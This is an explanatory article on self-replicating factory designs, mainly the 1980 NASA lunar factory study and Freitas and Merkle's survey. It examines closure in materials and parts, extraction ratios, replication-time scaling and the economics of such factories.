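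If factories stand on a grid of square plots and each can build only on the four plots next to it, there can be no more than 181 factories after nine steps and 841 after twenty. Doubling at each step would give 512 and over a million. Even on a hexagonal grid, where each plot has six neighbours, the limit after nine steps is 271, which is fewer than the 326 in the sequential plan. That plan therefore works only if the mobile constructors can drive past neighbouring factories to reach empty ground.

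The team reasoned that an enclosed factory could keep contributing if the layout left channels for materials, power and instructions, or if the inner factories rearranged themselves or specialised. They concluded that exponential growth could continue until the designers or the surroundings stopped it.

The 4,000 tons of soil needed for one copy of the LMF fill about 2,200 cubic metres at the density the team used for its storage hoppers. A pit 2 metres deep would have to cover about 1,100 square metres to supply that much, roughly a tenth of the copy's floor area of 11,300 square metres.

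Transport gets harder as the disc expands. The need for soil grows with the disc's area, but the width of the roads into the interior grows only with its radius. At the start, a loader enters each 5-metre corridor about once every eight hours. At 512 times the original size, the factory would be 2.7 kilometres across, and every 5 metres of road width would have to carry a load about every 21 minutes.

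The length of the journeys matters less at first, because the team had already assumed that the loaders would drive 20 kilometres to the pit. The factory would not extend that far from its centre until it had grown about 110,000-fold. That would take almost 18 working years of simple doubling, so the factory would reach that size about 36 years after the landing. From then on, each ton of soil would have to travel further than the team had allowed for, and the factory would need more mining robots for every ton it made.

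## How much of itself was the lunar factory meant to make?

The team wanted the LMF to make every part of its copy, including the computer chips. Freitas and Merkle describe the design goal as 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had assumed at most 90 to 96% closure.

Energy closure largely follows from the other two, because a factory that can make solar cells, wire and supports can copy its solar canopy. The difficult questions are about materials and parts.

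### Three tests for a complete copy

A factory that can make every part of its copy may still make too few of them or make them too slowly, so Freitas and Gilbreath use three tests. A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of item it needs, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can do this within the replication time.

The team applied these tests to 11 functions, such as mining, extracting materials, making parts, inspecting them and repairing machines, which gives 33 questions to ask about a draft design. If the factory cannot make some item, or cannot make enough of it, the designers add a machine. The new machine has parts of its own, so they go through the questions again. If the only problem is speed, they redesign a machine or accept a longer replication time. Once every answer is yes, they go through the design again to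 remove spare capacity.

Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly states how often it uses each letter. Correcting one number changes the letters in the sentence, which can make other numbers wrong.

The LMF's laser shows how making one machine requires further materials and parts. Many industrial lasers contained neodymium or yttrium, which are very rare on the Moon, so the team chose a carbon dioxide laser. That type also needs nitrogen, helium and accurately shaped mirrors. An adviser suggested that the laser could shape mirrors for the next laser, which would solve the mirror problem. But *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* concedes that nobody could yet settle the question of parts closure for the laser as a whole.

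In principle, the list of parts could keep growing forever. Freitas and Gilbreath's condition for it to stop is that making each part must require, on average, fewer than one new part. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires half a new kind on average. The first 1,000 require 500 more, those require 250, and so on, until the total approaches 2,000. In general, if each part requires *r* new ones, a list of N parts grows to:

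N + *r*N + *r*²N + … = N ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.9, the 1,000 parts grow to 10,000, and if *r* is 0.99, they grow to 100,000. A list can therefore stop growing and still be far too long for a 100-ton seed. In practice, *r* would probably fall as the list grew, because a longer list already includes more of what each new machine needs. The team did not estimate *r* for the LMF.

### How much soil does each element require?

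The team's most developed closure calculation is about chemical elements. Let O be an element's share of the finished factory's mass, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. Each kilogram of factory needs O kilograms of the element, and each kilogram of soil yields E × I kilograms. The extraction ratio for that element is therefore:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

*Feasibility* lists the composition of soil from the Moon's dark plains, and the team assumed that the plant would recover 93% of every element. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of this soil, so for a factory that is half aluminium, R = 0.5 ÷ (0.93 × 0.068), or about 7.9. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million, so for a factory that is 1% copper, R = 0.01 ÷ (0.93 × 0.0000144), or about 747. The copper therefore requires 94 times as much soil as the aluminium.

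The 747 kilograms of soil that supply the copper also contain plenty of aluminium, so these two amounts need not be added together. The team assumed that the LMF would extract one element after another from the same soil, which makes its overall extraction ratio the highest ratio for any element. If each batch of soil yielded only one element, the overall ratio would be the sum of all the ratios.

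Improving the chemical plant would make little difference. Recovering all the copper instead of 93% of it would lower the ratio from 747 to 694, whereas removing copper from the design would lower it to 7.9. The LMF contains no copper and uses aluminium wires.

Richer soil would help more than better chemistry. The soil would have to be about 0.14% copper to bring copper's ratio down to that of aluminium. Copper ore mined on Earth is usually richer than that, so a factory on Earth with access to good deposits would not have the same problem as the LMF, which was meant to use ordinary lunar soil.

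A factory can also process less soil than full closure requires and go short of some elements. Its total materials closure is then:

C = the sum, over all elements, of whichever is smaller: O or R × E × I

Suppose the rest of the example factory, 49% of its mass, is silicon, which has an extraction ratio of 2.6. If the factory processes 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, it gets all the aluminium and silicon it needs but only about 1% of the copper, so its materials closure is 99.01%. To get the missing 0.99%, it has to process 93 times as much soil.

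### Closure for three lists of elements

The team calculated extraction ratios for three possible compositions. The first was their own estimate for the LMF. The second was "demandite", an imaginary substance with the average composition of the non-fuel minerals that Americans consumed in 1968. The third was a more complete list of materials used by American industry in the mid-1970s. The last column below is based on the LMF's processing rate of 40 tons of soil a year per ton of factory.

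| Composition | Number of elements | Extraction ratio for full closure | Implied replication time (working years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMF | 18 | 45 | 1.1 |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | 41 |
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 | 75 |

Freitas's earlier ratio of 26,800 for 84 elements was for asteroid material, and the team also changed the definition of the ratio for the lunar study.

Demandite and the US industry list are loose guides to what a factory contains, because they describe everything an economy uses. A country's mineral consumption includes fertiliser and road salt, for example, which don't go into machine tools. The composition of the country's factories would be a better comparison.

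According to Freitas and Zachary, all three compositions pass 90% closure at extraction ratios between 2 and 14. Most of a factory's mass consists of common elements, and nearly all the extra soil is needed to obtain the rest. The team suggested that importing the last 5 to 10% from Earth might be cheaper.

High closure by mass can be misleading, however. The LMF's budget allows for only 4 kilograms of boron, which the factory adds to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. This is 0.004% of the mass of a 100-ton factory. If the factory could supply all its materials except the boron, it would have 99.996% materials closure and still be unable to make its chips as designed.

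Another measure in the NASA report, the Tukey ratio, is the mass of supplies from outside divided by the total mass of inputs needed for replication, so a factory with complete closure scores zero. It has the same limitation, because a kilogram of chips counts as much as a kilogram of steel. It also depends on what counts as an input. For a factory that imports 5 tons per 100-ton copy, the ratio is 5% if the inputs are finished materials, but about 0.1% if they include 4,000 tons of raw soil.

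### How the team got down to 18 elements

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector* describes how the team compiled the LMF's list of substances. They began with materials for structures, insulation, electronics and magnets. They added the chemicals needed to produce those materials, then the chemicals needed to produce those chemicals, and so on until nothing new appeared. The final list has 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 additional process chemicals.

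The plant needs only a tiny amount of boron, but making it takes many chemical steps. The plant treats a boron mineral with sodium carbonate, then uses sulphuric acid to turn the product into boric acid. Heating converts this to boron oxide, and magnesium removes the oxygen. To purify the boron, the plant combines it with chlorine and passes the resulting gas, mixed with hydrogen, over hot filaments. The plant also has to get all these reagents from lunar soil.

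The team also had to replace some ordinary industrial methods. Manufacturers of sulphuric acid used platinum or vanadium compounds as catalysts, but iron oxide also works and is easy to obtain on the Moon. Nitric acid was harder to make. The usual method also needs platinum, so the team considered passing nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark. This converts only about 2.5% of the gas even in ideal conditions, and commercial producers had rejected it because it wastes energy.

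The system is impressive for a summer study, but it has gaps. The team did not know which lunar minerals would supply the boron and had not investigated what the purification filaments could be made of. Their list of 18 elements also leaves out the helium in their laser, although they knew of no significant omissions. Lunar soil contains enough helium for the laser, so this omission is easy to fix.

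### Would there be enough of each element?

According to the appendix, a rigorous proof would require the mass of every element in every machine, which was beyond the scope of the study, so the team estimated the needs that seemed most critical. They used their trial extraction ratio of 40, partly because it avoided two problems. Below a ratio of about 10, the soil would supply too little hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine. Above about 100, the factory would have difficulty processing the soil within a year. Some earlier designs had ratios of only 1.1 to 1.7, but they extracted about half a dozen elements, and the team expected them to achieve at most 60 to 90% materials closure.

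The 4,000 tons of soil would contain 280 tons of aluminium and 400 tons of iron, far more than a 100-ton copy could use. The team's concern was hydrogen. The soil would supply about 200 kilograms, and the factory would need an estimated 190, mostly for water, ammonia and acids, leaving 10 for spills and leaks. The plaster moulds alone would tie up 483 of the factory's 700 kilograms of water. The team warned that a major leak could seriously endanger the factory.

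The estimates for eight hydrogen compounds add up to exactly 95% of the supply, with the other 5% reserved for losses. This suggests that, for at least some of the compounds, the team divided up the hydrogen they expected to have instead of working out each need independently.

The nitrogen supply was almost as tight, although the team called hydrogen the only critical element. They considered separately how much ammonia or nitric acid the available nitrogen could make, but the factory needs both. The 300 kilograms of ammonia and 600 kilograms of nitric acid in the budget contain 380 of the 400 kilograms of nitrogen available. With the soil composition and 93% recovery from the closure calculation, the supply would be only 355 kilograms, and an extraction ratio of 40 would be slightly too low.

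Nitrogen probably also explains the LMF's calculated ratio of 45. The team said they took the LMF's composition from the chemical appendix, but the only full list of element masses there shows the maximum amounts available at a ratio of 40. Treating those maximums as the factory's needs gives a ratio of 45.1 for nitrogen, the highest on the list. The 45 would then be mostly the team's assumed 40, adjusted for incomplete recovery and a slightly lower nitrogen content. It may be about right, since the estimated needs for ammonia and nitric acid give 43, but it is weak evidence that the design achieves closure.

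Fluorine is a bigger concern. The acid-leaching plant recycles its fluorine, but each new plant needs its own initial stock. The study behind the team's estimates put about 31.5 tons of fluorine in an 823-ton plant. At that ratio, a 2.5-ton plant needs roughly 90 kilograms, and the LMF's supply of 400 kilograms would be enough for a plant of about 10 tons.

But a plant able to leach all 4,000 tons of soil would weigh at least 38 tons and need about 1.5 tons of fluorine, which would raise the extraction ratio to about 90. The LMF's materials closure therefore depends on most of the soil bypassing the leaching plant.

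### From materials to parts

Materials closure does not guarantee parts closure. Making a ball bearing from steel, for example, takes precise grinding and measurement. Small plaster castings are usually accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, which is much too coarse for a good bearing. The laser would have to finish such parts, or the designers would have to avoid them.

According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, to prove parts closure the team would have to list every type and size of part in the seed, down to screws and washers, and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. They estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours even for a very simple system, compared with the roughly 1,600 hours that four people working full time have in ten weeks.

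They therefore argued from a general list of machine parts, including bolts, shafts, springs, pipes, seals and hoses. They assumed that lunar machines would contain much the same kinds of parts as machines on Earth. If the LMF could make everything on the list, parts closure would at least be plausible.

This is a reasonable first check, but the appendix does not match the listed parts to the factory's four processes. It states only that those processes can make "most parts" to high accuracy. Flexible seals and hoses would be difficult to make because none of the four processes makes rubber or plastic. The list also omits sensors, lenses and electronics, which an automatic factory would need.

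Some later work has tried to connect materials and parts more closely. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) treats closure from raw material to finished component as a constraint on the design of a lunar machine. It starts with a list of local materials, then describes how to extract and purify them and how to 3D print the machine's major components. The LMF design describes its chemistry in much more detail than its parts, so nobody could trace most components back to the soil in this way.

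### A finite set of machines

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro made a more general argument for parts closure. Taking apart every existing machine would yield a finite number of parts, many of them identical. Making those parts takes a finite number of operations, and one machine can often perform several operations. A finite set of machines can therefore make every machine part, including the parts of the machines in the set.

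The conclusion correctly rules out an endless list of parts, but it is of little help to the LMF because it sets no limit on the list's length. All the machinery in the world is also a finite set, and nobody could land it on the Moon. If each of industry's roughly 300 fabrication techniques needed a one-ton machine, the factory would need about 300 tons of fabrication equipment, not counting any chemical plant or solar cells.

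The argument also assumes that there are fewer operations than parts. This may be true of basic types of operation, such as drilling and milling, but a single part can require a long sequence of them. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* describes one metal block that needed 174 machining operations.

Flexible machines make the problem smaller. A computer-controlled line at Ingersoll-Rand, an American machinery manufacturer, could make about 500 different parts with only six machine tools. This supports von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's advice to standardise parts and limit the number of operations. But the line also had about 500 cutting tools, and a factory copying the line would have to make those as well.

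Freitas and Merkle argue that American industry as a whole already copies itself, so complete parts closure must be possible at that scale. Critics reply that American industry depends on human workers, who have to reproduce too. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system can copy all its equipment even if people control it. This is a fair answer if the question is only about equipment, but it does not show that the lunar factory could run unattended.

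Their other example is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, where construction began in 1918. Ford brought in iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber, largely from its own mines and plantations, and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines on the site. Freitas and Merkle credit it with almost complete parts closure "in the manufacture of automobiles". Self-replication would have required the complex to make all the parts of another River Rouge as well. It covered 1,100 acres, about 400 times the area of the LMF seed.

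Existing industry shows that closure is possible for a very large system that includes people. Engineers have yet to establish whether 100 tons of automatic machinery could achieve it, which depends heavily on electronics.

### The chip plant

The NASA report gives the chip plant a mass of 7 tons in one place and 3 tons in another, and does not explain the difference. The 7-ton figure comes from a personal communication, as does a power demand of perhaps 20 kilowatts. The 3-ton figure appears in brackets in the summary table.

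The seed's total mass includes neither the bracketed 3,000 kilograms nor the 7-ton electronics plant. Without electronics, the table's rows add up to between 63,120 and 145,550 kilograms, which the table rounds to 63,100 and 145,600. Adding the bracketed figure would give 66,120 to 148,550, and adding the plant instead would give 70,120 to 152,550. The power total also omits the plant, whose 20 kilowatts would raise the minimum from 0.47 to 0.49 megawatts.

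Freitas and Merkle later describe the 7-ton plant as part of the 100-ton seed. The extra mass matters little because the estimates vary so widely. A bigger problem is that the LMF would also have to copy the chip plant, which needs equipment such as vacuum pumps, very clean furnaces and precise optical instruments, all with parts of their own. Under the team's convergence condition, the parts list would be most likely to grow quickly here, but their fabrication appendix leaves electronics to a separate study by William Zachary.

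The chemical appendix covers many of the ingredients for making chips. The factory would have silicon, aluminium for wiring, and boron and phosphorus to adjust the chips' electrical properties. It would also have silane gas for processing silicon wafers, and acids and freon for etching patterns into them. According to the appendix, the 4 kilograms of boron would be enough for one to ten tons of chips, far more than the seed would need. The appendix also mentions refining silicon to 99.9999999% purity, but the team had not studied the process thoroughly.

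The team said the list included the reagents needed for microelectronics, but it omits photoresist and developer. Chip makers normally coat the silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and shine a pattern onto it. The developer brings out the pattern, and etching then removes material only where the film leaves the surface exposed. Photoresist and developer consist largely of elements that the factory could extract, but it would need additional chemical equipment to make them.

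The LMF might have been able to avoid photoresist. The team thought chip-making in space might not need liquid chemicals, and the fabrication appendix mentions lasers that could scribe lines 5 to 10 micrometres wide on silicon wafers, about the size of the features on the first microprocessors of the early 1970s. But scribing lines is only one step in making a chip, and the team did not show that the LMF could do without the usual patterning process.

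The report's main chapter and appendices also give no output for the chip plant, so readers cannot tell from them whether it would make enough chips, or make them quickly enough. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine weighing several tons and making one chip a minute could produce its own mass in chips in 24 days. That is correct only if each chip weighs several ounces, which is their figure for the combined weight of all the chips in the machine. If each chip weighs one gram, a 3-ton machine would need nearly six years.

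Even the corrected figure is not a chip plant's replication time, because the plant does not consist mainly of chips. The figure does show how little mass such a plant produces for its size. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who argued that microelectronics is at the top of "everyone's list" of vitamin parts because making a few ounces of chips takes tons of equipment.

Another team at the 1980 summer study took a more gradual approach. Their chapter in Freitas and Gilbreath describes a factory in Earth orbit, supplied from the Moon, that would start by making simple structures from used Space Shuttle fuel tanks. It would make electronic components in the medium term and robots in the long term. The team expected "near-closure" rather than complete closure. The LMF had no intermediate stage because it needed to make both chips and robots for its first copy.

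## What did Freitas and Merkle's 2004 survey conclude about replication times?

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle collected several designs for large self-replicating systems, including the LMF, and compared their replication times with their masses, using living things as a benchmark. They concluded that heavier machines generally take longer to copy themselves, and that a large factory would probably take months or years to make each copy. They thought this was too slow to be profitable, so they expected commercial self-replicating machines only at microscopic scale.

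The book covers physical machines of every size, proposed and built. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Moshe Sipper (2005), whose terminology the book adopts, counted 3,278 references in it and called it the definitive reference on the subject.

The survey's most original part is a map of possible designs, with 137 properties such as the number and size of a machine's parts and how much of its control comes from outside. Freitas and Merkle calculate that these properties combine into more than 10⁷⁰ types of machine, which requires an average of just over three options per property. Nobody knows how many of these types would work. In an earlier conference abstract, they had counted over 100 properties and more than 10⁵⁰ types, so the total depends heavily on how finely they divide the properties.

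Freitas and Merkle both had a strong interest in molecular manufacturing, which means building things by placing individual atoms or molecules in exact positions. In their introduction, they present the survey as groundwork for designing machines that could do this. They had also helped write a patent on the subject for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. Their economic conclusion favours the kind of machine they were working on, so it matters how much of it follows from the data.

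### An interstellar probe on a 500-year schedule

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, adapted the Project Daedalus starship so that it could land near another star, copy itself and send the copy onwards. The probe would put a 443-ton seed on a small moon of a giant planet. (The NASA report's figure of 433 tons is probably a misprint.) Over 500 years the seed would grow into a 346,000-ton factory, which would then spend another 500 years building one new probe weighing over 10 million tons with its fuel.

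Growing from 443 to 346,000 tons takes 9.6 doublings, or one every 52 years. Freitas and Merkle give 53.7 years, which is the doubling time if Freitas's rounded growth rate of 1.3% compounds annually. The seed takes about 75 years to replicate, but the mass doubles sooner because new machines start work before a whole copy is complete.

The 500 years are therefore a bootstrapping time. At the design's extraction ratio of 26,800, each ton of machinery would have to process about 54 tons of rock a year over 500 years. Over 75 years, it would have to process about 357 tons a year, which is nine times the LMF's rate.

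Freitas chose the 500-year schedule. His equations determine how many doublings the seed needs, but a 250-year schedule with a doubling time of 26 years would also satisfy them. The refineries would then have to work twice as fast or weigh twice as much. Their assumed performance was already ambitious, at ten times that of a proposed lunar aluminium plant. They would process about 2,060 times their own mass in ore each year, compared with 52 to 261 times for the LMF's chemical sector.

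The design assumes that the factory can produce all its own materials and parts, including 84 elements and its electronics. But the seed has no power plant, so it uses the probe's 412-megawatt supply, which is not counted in the seed's 443 tons. The seed needs only 18 megawatts at first, so if demand rose in proportion to mass, the factory could double four times before it had to build a power plant.

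Freitas estimated that a ton of chip-making robots would produce about 32 kilograms of chips a year, so they would need 32 years to make their own mass in chips. At that rate, the seed would have to carry 709 tons of them, far more than its total mass. He proposed instead sending general-purpose robots made from the same modules, letting them multiply for 267 years and then converting them into chip makers.

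Wear is a more serious problem, because a factory grows only if its machines can make their own mass before they wear out. Freitas cites 30 years as the maximum working life of an industrial plant, and every 19 years he replaces the balloon-borne factories that collect fuel. For the other machines, he allows spare parts equal to only 0.09% of their mass each year. If those machines lasted 30 years, about 3.3% of the equipment would wear out each year, while the factory would make only 1.3%. The seed would shrink unless it could rebuild old machines much faster than make new ones from ore.

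### A machine shop that makes its own parts

In 1980 William Bradley, a consultant at NASA headquarters, considered whether an ordinary machine shop could copy itself. He had visited Sprout-Waldron, a manufacturer in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that had its own foundry and machine shop and maintained its own machine tools. He thought the plant could duplicate itself with human help, except perhaps for the foundry.

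Freitas and Merkle reprint much of Bradley's report. His test is to list every part of every machine in the shop and check whether the shop can make it. If the shop can make them all, skilled operators with raw materials and energy can copy the whole shop. This tests parts closure, with people supplying the information.

The main machines are a lathe for round parts, a jig borer for accurately placed holes and a milling machine for flat surfaces and grooves. Bradley thought one general-purpose machine might do all three jobs and copy itself. People would first show that the shop could make a copy, and only then would robots, which he called "factons", replace them.

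The factons could make most of their own parts, but Bradley expected their chips and memory to come from outside. The shop would also need a supply of power, electric motors or drive belts, abrasives, heating equipment and steel stock, so its closure would be partial. Unlike the NASA team, Bradley started from machines that already existed. Hobbyists had already built lathes, drill presses and milling machines from simpler tools.

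He gave no mass or replication time. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a later proposal for a machine shop with a robot machinist, gives the mass of a normal shop as 6,250 kilograms. The proposed shop would be a fifth as long, wide and high, so it would weigh 50 kilograms.

### Auxons in the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-replicating system for deserts on Earth. Robots called auxons would dig up soil, carry it to electric ovens, turn the products into parts and assemble more robots and solar panels. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres across, with one for every 10 square metres, and would run on a grid of ceramic tracks that also supplied their power. The population would double every three to six months. Each robot would last for several doublings, so wear would not stop growth, whereas it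 might for the probe.

The auxons would have no central computer like the LMF's. Each would respond to conditions nearby. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* quotes Lackner as wanting the robots to be cheap and dispensable.

Lackner and Wendt's colony would grow fast partly because it used only the ten most common elements in desert soil. It would not have to process much more soil than it turned into machinery, whereas the LMF would process 40 times as much. Silicon would first remove the oxygen from iron, sodium, potassium and magnesium. Carbon would then turn the resulting quartz back into silicon and extract the aluminium. Further steps would recover the carbon, so the process would need no outside chemicals once started.

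The ovens would run at up to 2,300°C, and Lackner and Wendt acknowledged that hydrogen was very likely to leak at 1,800°C. It could also explode in air. Some of the chemistry had worked on an industrial scale. Bass reports that Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, but the process was too expensive. Lackner and Wendt expected cheap solar energy to solve that problem.

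Freitas and Merkle found no attempt to show complete materials closure in Lackner and Wendt's study, which listed the elements in the soil but not those in the auxons, furnaces, sensors or chip plant. It is therefore unclear whether ten elements would be enough.

Bass describes a colony that starts at the size of a football field, doubles every six months and could cover the continent in ten years. Those figures don't agree. In ten years, a 5,000-square-metre colony would double twenty times and cover only about 5,000 square kilometres. Covering North America would take 16 years, or eight if the colony doubled every three months.

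### Replication time against mass

Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 biological species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposals. Their trendline, with *t* in seconds and *M* in kilograms, is:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

The formula gives a replication time of 206 days for a one-kilogram replicator, and only ten times as long for one 10,000 times heavier. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, it gives a realistic 53 minutes.

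The three large designs fit less well:

| Design | Mass | Replication time in the survey | Time from the trendline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probe's seed | 443 tons | 53.7 years | 14.6 years |
| LMF | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years |
| Auxon | about 20 kg | 0.38 years | 1.2 years |

Freitas and Merkle describe all three as close to the line. The probe is almost four times slower than the line, and the LMF is ten times faster, or five times faster if its working year takes two calendar years. These gaps may look small on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass. Freitas and Merkle also include 3D printers of 200 to 500 kilograms, with an "effective" replication time of one to three months. They place these about an order of magnitude below the line, the same as the LMF's tenfold gap.

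How fast replication time rises with mass also varies between the designs. It rises as roughly the 0.11 power of mass from the auxon to the LMF, but as the 2.7 power from the LMF to the probe, because the probe's seed is only 4.4 times heavier and takes 54 times as long to replicate.

The auxon's position also depends on what counts as the machine. The 20 kilograms are presumably the mass of one robot, but only a colony of auxons can copy itself. A football field with one robot per 10 square metres would hold about 500 robots, weighing 10 tons without tracks, ovens and solar panels. For 10 tons, the trendline gives a replication time of 5.6 years, about 15 times the assumed figure.

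Other proposals are even further from the trendline. Freitas and Merkle quote a plan for a partly self-replicating space industry with a seed of under 50 tons and doubling times as short as two months. The trendline gives over eight years for a seed of 50 tons. The comparison is unfair because the system would not make all of its own parts, but it also shows that the share of parts a system makes can matter far more than its mass.

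### Why the line is a poor guide to factories

For designs that nobody has built, the chart mostly shows their designers' assumptions. If the NASA team had chosen a replication time of five years instead of one, the LMF would have been much closer to the line without any change in what engineers knew about factories.

Measurements from working machines would be better evidence, but there were hardly any. Sipper organised a contest for self-replicating machines at a 1998 conference, with a $1,000 prize, but Freitas and Merkle report that nobody entered. One machine on the chart, a simple LEGO robot that people had built by 2004, copied itself much faster than the line implies.

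Living things make up 93% of the 135 organisms and machines. Freitas and Merkle explain in their appendix that "replication time" means the time between cell divisions for microbes, the time until first flowering for trees, and the gestation time for mammals and birds.

A blue whale, for example, weighs roughly 100 tons, as much as the LMF, and the trendline gives a replication time of ten years for that mass. A whale takes about that long to reach breeding age, but it carries a calf for only about a year, and the calf weighs just a few tons at birth. A factory's replication time covers its whole mass, so gestation is a poor comparison. The theory that Freitas and Merkle cite for the fourth root is about age at first reproduction, which they did not plot for mammals and birds.

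The theory also depends on how animals use energy. They distribute it through branching networks, and their energy use rises as about M^(3/4), so a heavier animal has less energy per kilogram. The time it needs to build another animal of its own size therefore rises as M ÷ M^(3/4), or M^(1/4).

Factories don't have to follow this rule. The LMF's solar canopy expands with its floor, so a larger factory would have the same power per ton. Two LMFs side by side weigh 200 tons and make 200 tons a year, so the pair takes no longer to copy itself than one does, whereas on the trendline doubling the mass adds 19% to the time. The extraction ratio and the amount of soil each ton of machinery can process determine the LMF's replication time, and neither has to rise with mass.

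Mass should affect replication time in some cases. If a small robot arm moves at the same speed as a large one, it finishes each movement sooner because it has less distance to cover. Time is then proportional to length, and therefore to the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle also conjecture, as Freitas first did in 1996, that a machine copies itself most efficiently when the parts it receives are about the size of the parts it contains. If a machine with large parts received small ones, it would first have to assemble them into bigger units.

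Freitas and Merkle describe, as an example, a cube-shaped machine that assembles units supplied by four cubes half its width, which in turn take parts from smaller cubes. Adding another stage twice as wide makes the system eight times as heavy but only quadruples its output, so it takes twice as long to produce its own mass. Replication time therefore increases with the one-third power of mass. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall showed that every system of this kind follows the same rule if each stage is an exact scale model of the next. To get the biological one-fourth power, a designer would have to scale length and width differently. A system 1,000 times heavier would take 10 times as long to replicate under the one-third power and 5.6 times as long under the one-fourth power.

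Freitas and Merkle were aware of much of this. They list complexity, the number of parts, the state of the raw material and outside control as factors in replication time, and they call for further study of whether biological scaling applies to machines. Until then, they suggest treating the performance of organisms as the minimum to expect of future machines. That is a reasonable hope, but it gives no reason to estimate that a 100-ton factory would take ten years to replicate rather than one.

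### Would the factory be obsolete before it was finished?

Freitas and Merkle's economic argument starts from their estimate that a modern industrial park or machine shop might copy itself in months to a year. At that rate, a millionfold expansion would take 20 doublings, or about 2 to 20 years. Throughout that time, an investor would have to pay skilled people to operate the machines by remote control and would have nothing to sell. The factory might also be out of date by the end. Venture capitalists usually want their money back in three to five years, so few would invest.

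These times don't come from the trendline. Twenty doublings in 20 years means one a year, which on the line corresponds to a 10-kilogram machine. Twenty doublings in two years means one every tenth of a year, which corresponds to a one-gram machine. At the line's ten years per copy, the LMF would need 200 years for twenty doublings. The economic argument therefore has to be judged separately from the chart.

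For microscopic machines, Freitas and Merkle assume a replication time of about 1,000 seconds and conclude that a millionfold expansion would take 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days. However, a millionfold expansion requires only about twenty doublings, which would take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

But a millionfold expansion of something microscopic is still very small. A machine on the trendline that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would weigh about 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, a hundredth as much as a bacterium, and a million of them would weigh 10 billionths of a gram. Making a ton of them would take 67 doublings, which would take less than a day at 1,000 seconds per doubling but over five years at one month per doubling.

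The assumed speed is therefore crucial, but Freitas and Merkle's own purely theoretical design for a molecular assembler does not support that assumption well. They calculate that the assembler would have to copy itself at least 1,000 times faster to match living things of its size. They claim only that it would be at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery.

The case against large factories has weaknesses too. After a factory has doubled every year for 20 years, half of its equipment is less than a year old and 97% is less than five years old. Only the design is old, and the owners can change that as the factory grows. Lackner and Wendt planned to do so by sending new blueprints to the assembly robots. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of the field, quotes the physicist Frank Tipler, who likewise argued in 1980 that an interstellar probe "cannot become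 obsolete", because its owners can radio it instructions for the latest devices.

Tipler's claim is too strong. A factory can adopt a new design only if it can make the new parts, which may require materials or processes it lacks. For example, the LMF would have to process far more soil to make a better motor that needed copper. Engineers would also have to test each change, since a mistake in the blueprints would spread to every later copy. Even so, a factory with good general-purpose tools could adopt many improvements, especially in software.

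An investment with a long wait can still be profitable if the factory grows faster than the investor's money could grow elsewhere. If capacity doubles every year for 20 years and each unit of capacity keeps its value, the final capacity is worth about 156,000 times as much as the seed's when investors discount future income by 10% a year, and about 5,500 times as much when they discount it by 30%. But if each doubling takes ten years, as on the trendline, capacity grows by only 7% a year and the investment loses money at either discount rate.

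Labour and demand could still make rapid growth unprofitable. If the number of operators had to double each time the equipment did, a seed with ten operators would need over ten million after 20 doublings. A millionfold increase in the supply of most products would also drive the price down long before the expansion was complete.

Very large projects are the exception. The solar cells that the Woods Hole group wanted to make on the Moon would have generated 500 gigawatts. The group estimated a cost of $1 billion per set of equipment, so launching the 4,096 sets needed, instead of growing them from one, would cost about $4 trillion. Lackner and Wendt similarly argued that removing carbon dioxide from the air would take so much machinery that buying it would bankrupt anyone who tried.

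Their case is harder to make on Earth than on the Moon, because an investor on Earth who wants a thousand machine tools can order them from existing industry, and may get them sooner than a seed could complete ten doublings. The Moon has no suppliers, so the alternative to waiting for a factory to grow is paying to launch every ton of equipment from Earth.

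## What happens if a factory imports the parts it cannot make?

A lunar factory could make its own frames, pipes and solar panels and import chips, bearings and instruments from Earth. This would make the first factory much easier to design, but every copy would need another shipment. Engineers disagree about whether to accept those shipments or to keep simplifying the machines until they need nothing from Earth.

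### What the 90 to 96% estimates measured

Around 1980, several studies estimated that industry in space could reach 90 to 96% closure. Freitas and Merkle point out that these studies were about making particular products, not copying the factory.

*Off Planet Industry* (Smith, 1980) describes a plant that Smith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed for Earth orbit or beyond. It would use lunar material to make parts for one 10-gigawatt solar power satellite a year. About 4,400 of the 100,000 tons it produced each year would come from Earth, so its output would be 95.6% lunar. A separate station would add another 3,400 tons of parts from Earth, lowering the lunar share of the finished satellite to about 92%, which Smith rounds to 90%.

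Neither percentage covers the plant itself, which had about 60 types of machine and a crew of 440. The study also left out the lunar mines and refineries. By this measure, a factory could reach 95% closure without being able to make any of its own machines.

General Dynamics Convair's *Lunar Resources Utilization* (1979) also arrived at 90% for a power satellite. According to the National Space Society, it concluded that lunar material would be cost-effective for a programme of more than 30 satellites. Space Studies Institute's *SPS Built of Lunar Materials* (1984) explains that the engineers began with a satellite made entirely on Earth and changed only a few materials and details. A satellite designed for lunar materials from the start might have needed fewer imports.

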